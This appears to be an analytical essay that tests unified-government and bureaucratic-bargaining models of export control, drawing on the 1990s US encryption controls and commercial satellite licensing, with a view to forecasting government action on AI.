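Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted a much larger role for the state in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expected Washington to recognize the importance of AI as capabilities grew, and some form of government AI project to exist by 2027 or 2028. He expected the leading companies to join it more or less voluntarily, researchers to move to secure sites, and Congress to pay for chips and electricity. He thought it mattered little whether the project formally belonged to the Defense Department or worked through contracts with the companies.

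*AI 2027* (2025), by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, is a month-by-month scenario. China steals the files of a leading American model early in 2027, and the US government responds by tightening security at the company that built it. Later that year, after a leak about a misaligned model, officials and company executives form a joint committee to oversee the work. The scenario has two endings, depending on whether the committee slows the work. A small group around the President makes most of the government's choices.

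*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, borrows from the theory of nuclear deterrence. It argues that any state trying to gain a decisive lead through AI would face sabotage from its rivals, and that all sides would know this, a situation it calls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. It also recommends that states track AI chips and protect model weights as they do the materials for weapons of mass destruction. The deterrence argument assumes, as the rational actor model does, that governments can recognise a threat, make credible threats in return and hold to them.

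### Where the two views predict different things

Both views can explain almost any single control after the fact, so a test has to use observations about which they make different predictions. There are at least five such observations.

1. *Reversals.* A unified government drops or rewrites a control when the facts change: a rival catches up, a test reveals a new danger, or the cost turns out higher than expected. If agencies are bargaining, a control may reverse with the facts unchanged, because a losing department has reached the President, an official has left, or the issue has moved to another committee. The thing to record is what changed in the weeks before. A reversal after a new president takes office fits either view and should count for neither. So should one where officials had plainly been learning as they went.

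2. *Contradictory orders.* On the unified view, two orders in force at the same time should fit together, and where they seem not to, officials should soon correct one of them. On the other view, one department can restrict a company while another depends on it, and this may go on for months because different people are responsible for each order. How long the contradiction lasts is better evidence than whether it occurs, since large governments make mistakes under any theory.

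3. *Who holds the authority.* If the government has one strategy, moving an item from one department's list to another's should change the paperwork and little else. If agencies matter, approvals, conditions and delays should all change while the threat stays the same. Transfers have dates, so this allows a comparison of before and after. There is a trap in it, however: a government that has already decided to relax a control may transfer the item as a way of doing so.

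4. *New evidence.* A single planner who learns that a model is dangerous will respond in proportion to the danger. Rival agencies will read the same test result differently, and each will tend to find in it a reason for more of its own authority. Whether anything happens will depend on whether the office with the evidence can reach an office with the power to act. A serious finding might then produce nothing, and a weaker one that lands on the right desk might produce a letter the same day.

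5. *Durability.* On the unified view, a control lasts as long as the reason for it. On the bargaining view, it lasts as long as its sponsors keep their power, and longer if the route makes it hard to undo. Drezner (2000), in *Ideas, bureaucratic politics, and the crafting of foreign policy*, found something similar for agencies that officials create to promote an idea: they face a trade-off between surviving and thriving, and insulation from other bureaucracies helps them to survive. A control that one official imposed by letter should therefore be fragile even if the threat is growing, and one that several departments wrote into a statute may stay in force after everyone has stopped worrying about the threat.

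## Encryption: how authority moved to Commerce while the security agencies kept a vote

In 1996 President Clinton moved civilian encryption from the State Department's export list to the Commerce Department's. The threat that the controls addressed had not changed, so the transfer is a good test of whether it matters which department holds the authority. The transfer mattered less than software companies had hoped, because Clinton kept most of the old restrictions.

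Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key, a secret string of binary digits (bits), can read it. Each bit added to the key's length doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper might have to try. The NSA feared that encryption would make the foreign communications it intercepted unreadable, and the FBI feared the same for court-approved wiretaps.

*Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), a National Research Council study requested by Congress, reports that in January 1996 an MIT student broke a message encrypted with a 40-bit key in eight days, using one $83,000 computer that tried 830,000 keys a second. Trying every key would have taken 15 days. A 56-bit key has 65,536 times as many possible values, so the same machine would have needed about 2,700 years to try them all.

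### State's list and the 40-bit deal

In the mid-twentieth century, almost no one outside governments had strong cryptography. That began to change in 1976, when Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published a way for two strangers to agree on a secret key over an open line. Around the same time, the US government published the 56-bit Data Encryption Standard (DES) for unclassified data, and banks adopted it.

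Exporting encryption, however, required a licence from State because encryption was on the US Munitions List, and State relied on the NSA's technical judgement. The National Research Council describes how, in practice, a company discussed its product with the NSA, changed it if needed, and only then applied. The NSA counted the time from the formal application, which made licensing look quick, while companies counted from the first meeting. One company was still waiting after more than a year for a licence that its government contacts had called a formality.

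The Council's committee concluded that the controls were meant to delay the spread of strong encryption abroad and to let officials watch and influence what companies were developing. Senior intelligence officials accepted that they would eventually lose access to foreign communications, and the NSA aimed to delay that loss. Its aim was similar in December 2026, when, according to The New York Times, it asked two AI companies to pause their cryptography research.

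Companies wanted their products on Commerce's list mainly because its rules gave officials less discretion. State had no deadline, could refuse a licence on grounds as general as the national interest, and did not have to defend its decisions in court. Commerce had to decide within 120 days, have specific grounds for refusal, and consider whether foreign firms sold an equivalent product, and its decisions could be challenged in court.

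In 1992 the government and the Software Publishers Association, a trade group, agreed that mass-market programs with 40-bit keys could move to Commerce's list. The Council's committee could find no analytical reason for the number 40 and thought it was most likely a political compromise among all the parties, which would make it what Allison called a resultant. State published the conditions for the move in its own newsletter and could change them without asking for public comment.

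The security agencies had already shown that they could keep influence after losing formal authority. In the Computer Security Act of 1987, Congress put a Commerce agency in charge of standards for the government's unclassified computers. That agency is now the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses CAISI. *Privacy on the Line* (1998), by Whitfield Diffie and Susan Landau, describes a 1989 memorandum between NIST and the NSA that gave the NSA half the seats on a joint working group, and so a strong say over the standards.

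### The Clipper chip

The FBI wanted more than export controls, and in a classified 1992 report it proposed prohibiting encryption that police could not decrypt in real time. Jarvis and Martin's *A Milestone in Encryption Control* reconstructs what happened next from documents and interviews with officials, campaigners and executives of the period.

The new Clinton administration chose a milder plan in 1993. The government would design the Clipper chip, which would protect telephone calls with strong encryption. Federal agencies would hold the keys "in escrow" and release them to police who had a court order. Stewart Baker, then the NSA's general counsel, recalled Vice President Gore saying that escrow dealt with the problem elegantly, while every other option required unsatisfying compromises.

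Escrow suited everyone who took part in the decision, because the NSA and the FBI kept their access and the White House could tell the public that it supported strong encryption. Customers had no part in the decision. They were offered a telephone to which the government held a spare key, but buying one was voluntary, and hardly anyone outside the government did. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed how a user could keep the encryption and defeat the government's access.

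The administration kept the idea, but in July 1996 it proposed that private companies hold the keys, and it began to call the scheme "key recovery", on the theory that customers would want a way back into their files if they lost a key. Some probably did want that for stored files, but nobody needs a spare key to a phone call that has ended, and the FBI most wanted to listen to phone calls.

### The interest that no agency represented

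The National Research Council released its report on 30 May 1996. Washington Technology's *NRC Recommendations Could Enhance Security* (1996) summarized its advice as weaker controls on encryption and stronger measures against criminals who used it. Thirteen of the committee's sixteen members had security clearances, and those thirteen concluded that the debate did not depend on classified facts. This weakened one of the security agencies' standard arguments, that outsiders would agree with them if they had the same information.

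The National Research Council found that the executive branch lacked "a coherent voice" and had no good process for reconciling agencies' views. It also found that the NSA spoke for the classified parts of government and NIST looked after the unclassified parts. But no agency had the job of promoting information security for companies and private citizens, who therefore had "no formal place at the policy-making table".

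Commerce represented sellers of encryption, which is not quite the same as representing users. This matters because a forecaster who lists agencies and their positions will miss any interest that no agency represents.

The committee also found that the controls had weakened products inside the United States, where encryption was legal at any strength. Netscape offered its browser online with weak encryption, because foreigners could download it, and sold a stronger version in shops. Most Americans downloaded the weaker version. Microsoft shipped Windows NT 4 worldwide with a 40-bit encryption module, which American customers could replace but often would not. The FBI told the committee in writing that export controls may well have slowed sales of encryption at home, an effect that benefited the FBI although Congress had never voted for it.

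The committee recommended making 56-bit DES products easy to export and loosening controls over time without removing them. It also suggested a technical centre to help police deal with encryption, an idea the FBI had already proposed.

### The terms of the transfer

On 15 November 1996 Clinton signed a memorandum to his cabinet and an executive order. The memorandum, the White House's *Encryption Export Policy* (1996), moved all encryption to Commerce's list except products made for military use. Most of the conditions are in Executive Order 13026, the White House's *Administration of Export Controls on Encryption Products* (1996), and together the two documents removed most of what had made Commerce's list attractive:

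- The Justice Department, which includes the FBI, gained a vote on both appeal bodies and full membership of the Operating Committee for encryption cases.
- State, Defense, Energy, Justice and the arms control agency could review any encryption application.
- Commerce no longer had to take account of foreign products. Clinton declared that exports could do harm even where comparable foreign products existed, and that the facts were too secret for a court to examine.
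- Source code counted as a product and not as information, which would help the government in lawsuits about free speech.
- Posting encryption software on the internet counted as exporting it, unless the person posting it took adequate precautions against foreign downloads.
- If Congress passed a new export statute that did not allow adequate controls, encryption would go back to the Munitions List where the law permitted. The President would settle any dispute about this.

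The last condition was a threat aimed at Congress and Commerce, because a statute loosening the controls might have returned encryption to the department that companies were trying to escape.

Justice also became the sixth voter in appeals. If Defense and Justice both opposed an export, Commerce needed State, Energy and the arms control agency all on its side for a clear majority. After the arms control agency ceased to exist in 1999, Commerce needed both State and Energy. Defense and Justice could therefore block Commerce by winning over one more department.

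The Department of State's *Amendment to the International Traffic In Arms Regulations* (1996), published on 30 December, stated that the transfer did "not result in the decontrol of any of these items". Commerce's matching rule, *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List* (1996), came out the same day from the Bureau of Export Administration (BIS's name until 2002). It let a company export 56-bit products after one review, but only if the company submitted a business plan for developing or selling key-recovery products. Commerce would check progress against the plan every six months and renew the permission only if satisfied. The arrangement would end on 31 December 1998.

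This was an odd use of an export control. Officials allowed exports they considered risky in return for companies' promises to change their later products, including those sold to Americans, so that police could gain access to encrypted data. These terms look more like a compromise among Commerce, Justice and the NSA than something a single planner would choose.

Many firms accepted. Eleven, including Apple, IBM and Hewlett-Packard, formed an alliance in October 1996 to develop key recovery, and it grew to more than fifty members. But their commitment was doubtful. Jim Bidzos, who ran the encryption company RSA Data Security and had joined the alliance, wrote in *The New York Times* a year later that key recovery was like giving the government the keys to people's personal and professional lives.

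### How the bargain fell apart

Key recovery could work internationally only if other governments ran compatible schemes, and most would not. In 1997 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, published principles that did not support key recovery, and the European Commission rejected it that October. US companies would have struggled to sell foreign customers, such as a French bank, products whose keys the FBI could obtain.

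In Congress, the Security and Freedom Through Encryption (SAFE) bill would have lifted controls on most encryption exports and barred the government from requiring key recovery. Five House committees considered it in 1997. Judiciary and International Relations supported freer exports. The National Security Committee, which oversaw the Pentagon, rewrote the bill to keep the controls. The Intelligence Committee's version would have required encryption products sold in the United States to give police access. The Commerce Committee voted down a similar requirement. The committees divided much as the agencies they supervised had, and the House never voted on the bill.

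The bill came back in 1999 with 258 of the House's 435 members as co-sponsors. That was a majority, but 32 short of the 290 needed to override a veto, and the defence and intelligence committees rewrote the bill again. Slate's *The Lessons of the Crypto Wars* (2015) compares the bill's support to a lopsided House vote in 2015 against requiring backdoors.

The courts were divided. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, sued in 1995 because he could not get permission to publish Snuffle, a short encryption program he had written. In 1996 Judge Marilyn Patel in California ruled that source code is speech and that the licensing system violated the First Amendment. After the transfer to Commerce she found the new regulations "even less friendly to speech", and the government obtained a stay while it appealed. An appeals panel agreed with her two to one in May 1999, but at the end of September the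 court decided to rehear the case before a larger panel. In a similar case in Washington, Phil Karn wanted to export a disk of source code from a textbook that had already sold over 1,500 copies abroad. Judge Charles Richey dismissed that case in 1996, calling it a political question.

Faster computers were also undermining the 56-bit compromise. The National Research Council had expected DES to be good enough for most purposes for another decade. But in July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group that had sponsored Bernstein's lawsuit, used a purpose-built machine costing under $250,000 to find a DES key in less than three days.

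The administration retreated in two steps. In September 1998 it dropped the key-recovery condition for 56-bit products and allowed stronger ones for banks, health-care firms, online merchants and some others. On 16 September 1999 it announced a general relaxation, which Commerce put into effect on 14 January 2000 in the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000). Companies could sell encryption of any key length to any non-government customer, except in seven countries that the United States accused of supporting terrorism. They needed a technical review first, but could ship if they heard nothing within 30 days of a complete application. Sales to foreign governments still needed a licence, except for widely sold retail products.

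In return, the FBI got White House support for its technical centre. Along with the 1999 announcement, the White House asked Congress for $80 million for the centre, a kind the National Research Council had recommended three years earlier.

### Three forecasts from agency positions

In 1993 the NSA wanted delay, the FBI wanted access, State held the authority but had little of its own at stake, and Commerce wanted sales but had no power over strong encryption. A forecaster who knew this would naturally have predicted that limits would loosen slowly and that the government would back some scheme for police access. That forecast would have been correct for about four years, since the 40-bit limit survived until the end of 1996 and escrow remained official policy under changing names. The forecaster could still easily have made the mistake of expecting people to use Clipper. Agreement among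 agencies predicts what a government will propose, but some proposals also depend on customers, who can refuse.

In November 1996, knowing who could object, and on what grounds, was more useful for predicting encryption controls than knowing that authority had moved to Commerce. A forecaster who knew only about the move would have expected rapid loosening, and would have been wrong for nearly two years. Reading the order and counting the votes would have led to a more accurate forecast of strict controls with narrow exceptions.

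Only the 1998 forecast fails. The FBI and the NSA still opposed general decontrol, and their allies still had the votes to make licensing difficult. Someone reasoning from the agencies' positions would have predicted more exceptions for favoured industries and perhaps a slightly longer key length, and would have thought general decontrol within about a year unlikely.

The prediction failed partly because the votes held by Justice and Defense applied to individual licences. The relaxation came through a White House decision and a published rule, where those votes did not count.

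The forecast also left out what would happen if the agencies did not agree. In 1993 deadlock meant that the Munitions List stayed in force, which suited the NSA. By 1999 it might have meant a statute that took away the executive branch's power to restrict encryption exports, or an appeals court ruling that this power had never been constitutional. Neither was certain, since Clinton could veto the bill and the court was rehearing the case. But the security agencies had more reason to settle, even if their preferences had not changed. A list of the agencies' positions has to include how deadlock would affect each of them, since that can change while the positions stay the same.

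### Lobbyists, foreign products, judges and voters

Several causes other than agency bargaining could explain most of the retreat. Jarvis and Martin tested some of them by interviewing people from the period, eleven of the 55 they asked. They concluded that industry's fear of losing foreign markets was the main reason escrow failed. Bruce McConnell, who co-chaired Clinton's interagency committee on encryption, called industry "the biggest factor". William Reinsch, who ran export controls at Commerce, thought it important but not the only cause. This evidence is limited because the interviewees were recalling events from more than twenty years earlier and had reputations to protect. It also concerns the end of escrow around 1997, not the rule of 2000.

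Industry had opposed the controls since at least 1993, so its opposition alone can't explain why they fell in 1999. Its influence must also have grown, perhaps partly because no agency could answer its main argument, that foreigners would not buy escrowed products. Baker thought that escrow might have been made commercially acceptable, but that no one examined the companies' claim closely because nobody relied on the NSA for market studies. The NSA's influence came from its expertise, and the debate had shifted to what customers would buy, a subject on which it had none.

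Foreign competition is the explanation that best fits a government acting as a single planner, because controls make less sense once foreigners can buy the same thing elsewhere. Evidence of this competition was available early, but officials and companies interpreted it differently. In 1993 the Software Publishers Association counted 143 foreign encryption products and 133 American ones. In January 1996 Commerce and the NSA reported that they had found no general-purpose foreign software with encryption. Both findings could be right, because most foreign products were separate security tools. The National Research Council found amateurish flaws in several of them, and warned that ending the controls would not by itself secure foreign markets for American firms.

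By 1999 foreign competition was harder to dismiss. Companies worried that the European Union would let encryption move freely among its members and some other countries, and the administration promised in the January 2000 rule to keep American exporters from being disadvantaged. Foreign availability therefore probably explains the direction of the change. It explains the timing less well, because in 1996 Clinton had told Commerce that it need not act on foreign availability.

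Insiders disagree about how much the court rulings mattered. Richard George, a former technical director at the NSA, called them the main driver. McConnell, who was closer to the decision, said that no interagency brief or policy paper he worked on had treated them as material. The text of the 2000 rule gives some support to George's view. It let anyone post freely available source code online without a review, once they had sent Commerce a copy or the web address. That was close to what Bernstein had sued for. But Commerce explained the change as a response to open-source software, which would have been a good reason even without a lawsuit.

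Electoral motives are harder to test. Gore was running for president in 2000 and wanted support from the technology industry. Bidzos raised encryption with Clinton at a Democratic fundraiser in 1997. He says Clinton told him that his argument was the better one, but that the heads of the CIA, the NSA and the FBI were all urging caution. If votes had been the main reason for the change, a new president from the other party might have restored the controls. The Bush administration instead widened the exemption for mass-market products in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions and Clarifications to Encryption Controls in the Export Administration Regulations* (2002). The election therefore explains why the change came in 1999 better than it explains why the change lasted.

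Mario Daniels and John Krige's *Knowledge Regulation and National Security in Postwar America* (2022) describes a change of strategy in which American officials came to see commercial leadership as a source of military strength, according to a review in Phenomenal World. The reviewer thinks the book separates military and economic motives too neatly, and the encryption case supports that criticism. In 1996 the administration used the same regulation to promote exports and to make them conditional on police access. *Doomed to Repeat History?* (Kehl, Wilson and Bankston, 2015) tells the story from the campaigners' side. New America's *With Encryption Once Again under threat, OTI explores history* summarises the ending as policymakers endorsing strong encryption for the economy, security and civil liberties. This makes the ending sound more like persuasion than it was. Reinsch recalled that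 the FBI director "never understood".

Markets and technology best explain why the controls loosened, and the President's office best explains the timing. Agency bargaining explains the terms: the 40-bit key limit, Justice's vote, the six-monthly business plans, and the FBI's funding. The licence requirement for foreign governments is weaker evidence of bargaining because, although those governments were the NSA's main targets, a single planner weighing sales against intelligence would have made the same exception.

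### What remained

Controls on encryption continued after 2000. The Department of Commerce (2010) still defended them, arguing that encryption can hide hostile or criminal activity, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Administration Regulations* (2021) was still removing reporting duties. The key-recovery condition, which needed cooperation from companies and foreign governments, lasted about two years.

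The old limits also survived in software, and Bernstein argued in 2024 that the restrictions of the 1990s did lasting harm to security. Under the 1992 terms, exportable products could use keys of at most 512 bits for the step in which two computers agree on a secret. (This step uses a different kind of mathematics, so its keys have to be much longer than those used to encrypt the data itself.) Programmers built the weak option into web software, and much of that software still had it in 2015, when researchers showed that an attacker could force many browsers and websites to use it. It is less clear how much the controls delayed encryption in general. The National Research Council noted that few people used encryption even in the United States, where it was legal at any strength, and thought lack of interest was probably part of the reason.

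## Satellites: how Congress took a decision away from the agencies

Congress threatened to take control of encryption exports away from the executive branch but never passed a bill. In 1998 it did pass a law on commercial satellites, moving them from Commerce's list back to State's over President Clinton's objection. No president could return them until Congress gave permission in 2013.

| In force | What changed | Who changed it |
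|---|---|---|
| October 1992 | About half of commercial communications satellites move from State's list to Commerce's | The Bush administration, after a review that State led |
| November 1996 | The rest move to Commerce | President Clinton, on his agencies' joint advice |
| March 1999 | All go back to State | Congress, by statute |
| November 2014 | Most return to Commerce | State and Commerce, by rule, after Congress allowed it |

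### Why a satellite on a Chinese rocket is a military question

American companies began launching satellites on China's Long March rockets in 1990. The launches were cheap, and a 1995 agreement let China undercut Western launch companies by up to 15 per cent. But most of the Long March series used China's CSS-4 intercontinental nuclear missile as the booster, according to *China* (Kan 2003), a chronology for the Congressional Research Service. The CIA compared space rockets and long-range missiles across eleven kinds of technology and found that six were the same, four were similar, and one, the warhead, was unique to missiles.

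To get its satellite to arrive intact, a company has to discuss the rocket with the people who built it, including how the rocket and satellite will shake each other in flight. If the rocket explodes, insurers want to know why before they cover another launch, which gives the satellite's maker a reason to help find the fault. Defense and State officials told Congress's auditors, the General Accounting Office (GAO), that they worried most about the work of fitting satellite to rocket (*Export Controls*, 1997).

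The satellite itself can also be useful to an army if it resists jamming or passes signals directly to other satellites so that nobody on the ground can intercept them. This matters more when the buyer is Chinese than when China only supplies the rocket.

Experts disagreed about how much China's missile engineers could learn from a launch. John Pike of the Federation of American Scientists pointed out that the Long March was longer than the missile and carried a bigger nose cone, so it bent more in flight and had problems of its own. Henry Sokolski, a former Defense official, thought that every satellite transfer had helped China's military rocketry. Most of what the companies passed on was know-how about testing and diagnosis, and its effect on a missile is very hard to measure.

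### One product on two lists

In November 1990 President George H. W. Bush ordered his officials to take dual-use items off the Munitions List unless that would endanger significant security interests. Commerce wanted control of all commercial satellites. State and Defense insisted on deciding item by item, and a working group drew up nine militarily sensitive characteristics, including resistance to jamming, encryption devices and motors that can restart in orbit. Satellites with any of the nine stayed under State's control, and the others, about half, moved to Commerce in October 1992.

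In August 1993 the Clinton administration determined that China had sent missile equipment to Pakistan, so the law required it to refuse certain export licences. State argued that the sanctions stopped every satellite licence, while Commerce argued that they stopped none. In November, Kan reports, Clinton accepted a proposal from his National Security Adviser, Anthony Lake, to allow the export of the two satellites on Commerce's list and block the five on State's.

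China's offence and the sanctions were the same for all seven satellites, so whether each could be exported depended on which list it was on. The departments were arguing about what the sanctions law covered, although a single planner might have chosen the same split because the five were the more sensitive satellites. In January 1994, after the heads of Hughes and Martin Marietta had lobbied the White House, the administration exempted commercial satellites from the sanctions altogether.

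Satellite companies now had another reason to want Commerce's list, besides its deadlines and narrower grounds for refusal. GAO found that they also disliked State's duty to notify Congress of large sales, because notification could delay the sales.

### The agreement of March 1996

In October 1995 Secretary of State Warren Christopher followed an interagency committee's recommendation to keep the more advanced commercial satellites at State instead of giving them all to Commerce. Commerce objected and asked for a presidential review, and in March 1996 Clinton moved all commercial satellites to Commerce.

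When the decision became a scandal two years later, the press described it as a defeat for Christopher. He replied in the Los Angeles Times (*Satellite Exports*, 1998) that "No one was overruled" and that he had been satisfied with the safeguards State obtained. Papers that the Clinton library has since released support him. Lake and Laura Tyson, the President's economic adviser, wrote to Clinton on 8 March that Commerce, Defense and State had agreed after long debate, and Stern called the result "an interagency consensus" in a covering note, *Export Control Reform* (1996).

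Christopher had chosen the opposite five months earlier, so the agreement looks like a settlement that gave each side something. Commerce got the satellites. State and Defense got new grounds for refusing a sale to any country, and State kept control of sensitive parts sold separately. Encryption stayed on State's list, which Lake and Tyson called "a key priority" for the NSA, but Clinton moved it too eight months later.

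*Executive Order 13020*, which Clinton signed on 12 October 1996, also gave State and Defense a new voting rule. The Operating Committee now decided satellite cases by majority vote instead of leaving them to its Commerce chair, and any agency could still appeal. If State, Defense and the arms control agency agreed, they could stop a sale at this first committee without a senior official having to sign an appeal.

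The agreement came in March because Toby Roth, a Republican who chaired the House subcommittee on export law, was about to bring forward a bill with its own provisions on satellites. He had offered to drop them if the administration settled the matter itself. Lake and Tyson warned Clinton that some members of Congress would accuse him of favouring business over security. They expected Defense's support to blunt the criticism, which it did for two years.

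### Two failed launches and a newspaper story

On 15 February 1996, a month before Clinton's decision, a Long March rocket carrying an Intelsat satellite exploded after liftoff and hit a village. China reported six deaths, but the true number was probably higher. Chinese investigators blamed a bad solder joint in the guidance system. Insurers wanted confirmation from outside China, so Loral, which had built the satellite, formed a review committee that included engineers from Hughes.

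The committee met in Palo Alto and then in Beijing, where it interviewed more than 100 Chinese engineers and technicians. It accepted the Chinese explanation and advised further tests. On 7 May its draft report went to everyone who had attended, including the Chinese. Three days later Loral's head of export controls told the chairman not to send it. Loral then reported itself to the government.

Hughes had a similar case after another Long March destroyed one of its satellites in January 1995. Commerce had licensed the satellite, and a single licensing officer there approved the release of Hughes's accident report to the Chinese without asking State or Defense. Defense reviewed the papers in 1998 and concluded that Hughes had taught the Chinese how to correct serious flaws in the way they modelled a rocket's flight.

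Government experts knew about the Loral review long before the public did. In March 1997 an Air Force intelligence centre concluded that Loral and Hughes had helped China improve its missile guidance, and in May the Defense Department's technology security office reached the same conclusion. But CIA analysts at the time found no proliferation concerns. The Justice Department opened a criminal investigation that September.

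The New York Times reported all this in April 1998. It made matters worse for Clinton by also reporting that in February he had allowed Loral to export another satellite to China, although Justice had warned that this could damage its case, and that Loral's chairman had been the largest individual donor to the Democratic Party in 1996. Investigators at Justice reportedly found no evidence that Clinton had made the decision in return for the donations.

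### Section 1513

The House acted within six weeks. On 20 May, in votes on amendments to the annual defence bill, it voted 417 to 4 against new space agreements with China and 364 to 54 for a ban on exporting satellites there. The bill also contained a section that would return satellite export licensing to the State Department. In June the House voted 409 to 10 to create a committee under Christopher Cox, a California Republican, to investigate what China had obtained.

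The Senate's bill had no satellite provisions, but Senate Republican leaders wanted the transfer. In September negotiators from the two chambers kept the transfer and dropped the export ban. Section 1513 of *Public Law 105-261, Strom Thurmond NDAA for FY 1999, Sections 1511-1522* moved all satellites on Commerce's list to the Munitions List, effective 15 March 1999, "notwithstanding any other provision of law". Section 1514 required Defense officials to monitor foreign launches at the companies' expense, and required any American who helped investigate a failed launch to have a State licence.

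Samuel Berger, who had succeeded Lake, reportedly urged a veto. Clinton signed the bill on 17 October because he wanted the military spending it authorised for the year. In *Statement on Signing the Strom Thurmond National Defense Authorization Act*, Clinton (1998) said he was "strongly opposed" to the satellite transfer in the bill and complained that Congress had repeatedly supported giving satellites to Commerce before he did so.

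The complaint was fair, though different members prevailed each time. Roth's subcommittee wanted to help exporters, while the defence bill came from the committees that oversee the Pentagon. Lake and Tyson had described this division to Clinton in 1996, noting that the national security committees were "very protective" of munitions licensing. The committees remained divided even after the departments reached an agreement.

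The White House then looked for a way round the statute. Its staff reportedly drafted an order that would have given Commerce a continuing role, perhaps with a right to appeal State's decisions. The chairmen of six congressional committees warned Clinton against it in December. Under the plan State published in January 1999, Commerce could comment on licences but could not block them or appeal, while Defense had a veto. Krasner's argument that presidents can overrule their officials did not apply here, because the officials were now carrying out a statute.

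### Whether the security evidence drove the change

Specialists had collected real evidence of harm before any politician took it up. Lockheed Martin settled charges over a separate 1994 case for $13 million, Loral settled for $20 million, and Hughes and Boeing (which had bought Hughes's satellite business) settled for $32 million. The Cox Committee, made up of five Republicans and four Democrats, unanimously approved its report, which concluded that Hughes and Loral had given China missile design information without the required licences. On this account, Congress learned that a control was failing and tightened it, as a single careful planner would have.

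The order of events fits that account poorly. The damage assessments dated from the spring of 1997, but the rules did not change until newspapers printed the conclusions a year later. Congress passed the transfer in October 1998, and the Cox Committee approved its report on 30 December, after Clinton had signed the law that people usually attribute to its findings.

The 1996 transfer also did not cause either accident review. Clinton's change took effect in November 1996. Loral's review had ended by that May, and Loral had failed to consult State, the right department to ask. Hughes's report went out in 1995, under a Commerce licence that the 1992 split had made possible. Defense officials had not monitored three launches in 1995 and 1996 because Commerce had licensed the satellites. They began to require monitoring for Commerce licences only after the transfer, so supervision of some satellites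 became tighter.

Critics of the transfer had a better argument about influence. In June 1998, GAO's *Export Controls* testimony to Congress reported that Defense had less power over satellite decisions than before, that Congress no longer received notice of sales, and that some sanctions no longer applied. It also reported that the new safeguards did not cover satellites transferred under the first President Bush. Members who knew that one Commerce officer had cleared the Hughes report had reason to distrust the department.

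But Congress could have dealt with that more narrowly. Section 1514, on monitors and crash investigations, addressed what had gone wrong in China and exempted launches in allied countries. Section 1513 had no such exemption, so it put a British broadcaster's satellite launched from Florida under the same law as a missile. Worry about Chinese rockets would have been little reason to do that, while wanting to return authority to State and Defense would have been a good one.

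The losing agency is harder to identify. State and Defense had both agreed to the transfer, so neither could openly campaign against it. The opposition came from people lower down. Michael Maloof, a manager in Defense's technology security office, kept a diary of export cases in which he criticised both Commerce and his own superiors, and the Cox Committee received his information in August 1998. Ronald Pandolfi, a CIA analyst whose 1996 paper on Hughes the agency had not approved, briefed the Senate Intelligence Committee that September. Their information came too late to affect the House votes in May, so it can't have started the movement, but it did give the movement material. Their actions also show that a department's agreement does not bind everyone who works there.

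To foresee this in 1996, a forecaster would have done better to ask which congressional committee had lost something and whether that committee controlled a bill the President would have to sign. The Operating Committee's final vote count would not have revealed any of it.

Politics and evidence are hard to separate here, because the scandal depended on the Air Force and Defense assessments, which would probably have stayed in the files without it. The evidence seems to have been necessary for the change, but it does not explain why Congress chose a remedy that covered every satellite going to every country.

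Authority over licences did not decide every case either. In February 1999, three weeks before the transfer, the administration refused to let Hughes sell a mobile-phone satellite to a group with ties to China's military. Commerce still had jurisdiction and favoured the sale, but State and Defense objected and won. Under the 1996 rules, they could already block a sale when the political climate favoured them.

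### What the change cost American manufacturers

The Satellite Industry Association, a trade group, told members of Congress in 2001 that the law was hurting the industry. It said the American share of orders for large commercial satellites had fallen from 76 per cent in 1997 to 45 per cent in 2000, with European firms taking the rest. It also claimed that California had lost $1.2 billion in potential revenue and more than 1,000 new jobs.

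The percentages rest on few orders. American firms won 19 satellite orders in 1997, which implies a total of 25, and 13 of about 29 in 2000. Their annual orders fell by 6 over that period, while those of their European rivals rose by 10. If two of the European orders in 2000 had gone to American firms, the American share would have been 52 per cent. The association also measured from 1997, which it described as a high point, and starting from a peak will exaggerate any fall.

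The weak market that others blamed cannot explain a fall in share that had already happened by 2000. The drop in launches came later, from 35 commercial satellite missions worldwide in 2000 to 16 in 2001, and a smaller market need not favour Europeans.

Growing foreign competition is a better explanation. American rockets accounted for 22 of the world's 40 commercial launches in 1998 and 7 of 35 in 2000. The export law did not restrict launches from Florida, and companies had ordered most of the satellites that flew in 2000 before the law took effect, so American launch companies were losing ground for other reasons. Satellite makers may have been too.

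Supporters of the law could point to a June 2001 GAO report, cited by Kan, that found similar licensing times at State and Commerce. This weakens the complaint that State was slow, but GAO could only time the applications that companies made, so its figures would not include a foreign buyer who chose a French satellite to avoid the process.

China's missile sales also make it harder to tell how much the choice of department mattered. China won no commercial launches between 2000 and 2003, but from September 2001 new sanctions over missile exports blocked American satellites whichever department held the list. Delays had begun before those sanctions, however. State held the application for Loral's Chinasat-8, the satellite Clinton had cleared in 1998, until January 2001, when officials returned it without a decision.

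The clearest effect of the law itself was on what European companies built. Under Commerce's rules, a foreign product could be exported without American permission if its American content was below 10 or 25 per cent, depending on the destination. State's rules had no such threshold, so one American component could put a French satellite under State's control. Alcatel, a French manufacturer, designed the American parts out of a line of satellites and sold them as "ITAR-free", after the initials of State's arms regulations. Chinese rockets began launching them in 2005. A slump would not have given Alcatel a reason to avoid American parts, so the redesign was a response to the law. But it involved only a handful of satellites, too few to account for a fall of 31 percentage points, and China still got the satellites and the launch business.

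### The return to Commerce

Commerce also had allies in Congress. In 2001, Howard Berman, a California Democrat, proposed returning satellites to Commerce's control, except for those that China would launch. The House International Relations Committee approved the proposal. The Armed Services Committee struck it out the following March, and the House never voted on the bill. The committees had divided in the same way over encryption, but this time deadlock kept the stricter rule in place.

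Congress reopened the question in the defence act for fiscal 2010 by asking Defense and State to assess the risks. Their *Risk Assessment of United States Space Export Control Policy* (2012) took more than two years and cost Defense about $876,000. Gregory Schulte, a Defense official, said that the reviewers had gone "item by item, technology by technology", according to the department's own news story, *Report Urges Lifting Some Satellite Export Controls*. The reviewers concluded that most communications satellites, and the less capable satellites for observing the Earth, could move to Commerce without harming national security. One reason, Defense Daily reported, was that technologies such as satellite television had become mainly civilian over the previous 15 years.

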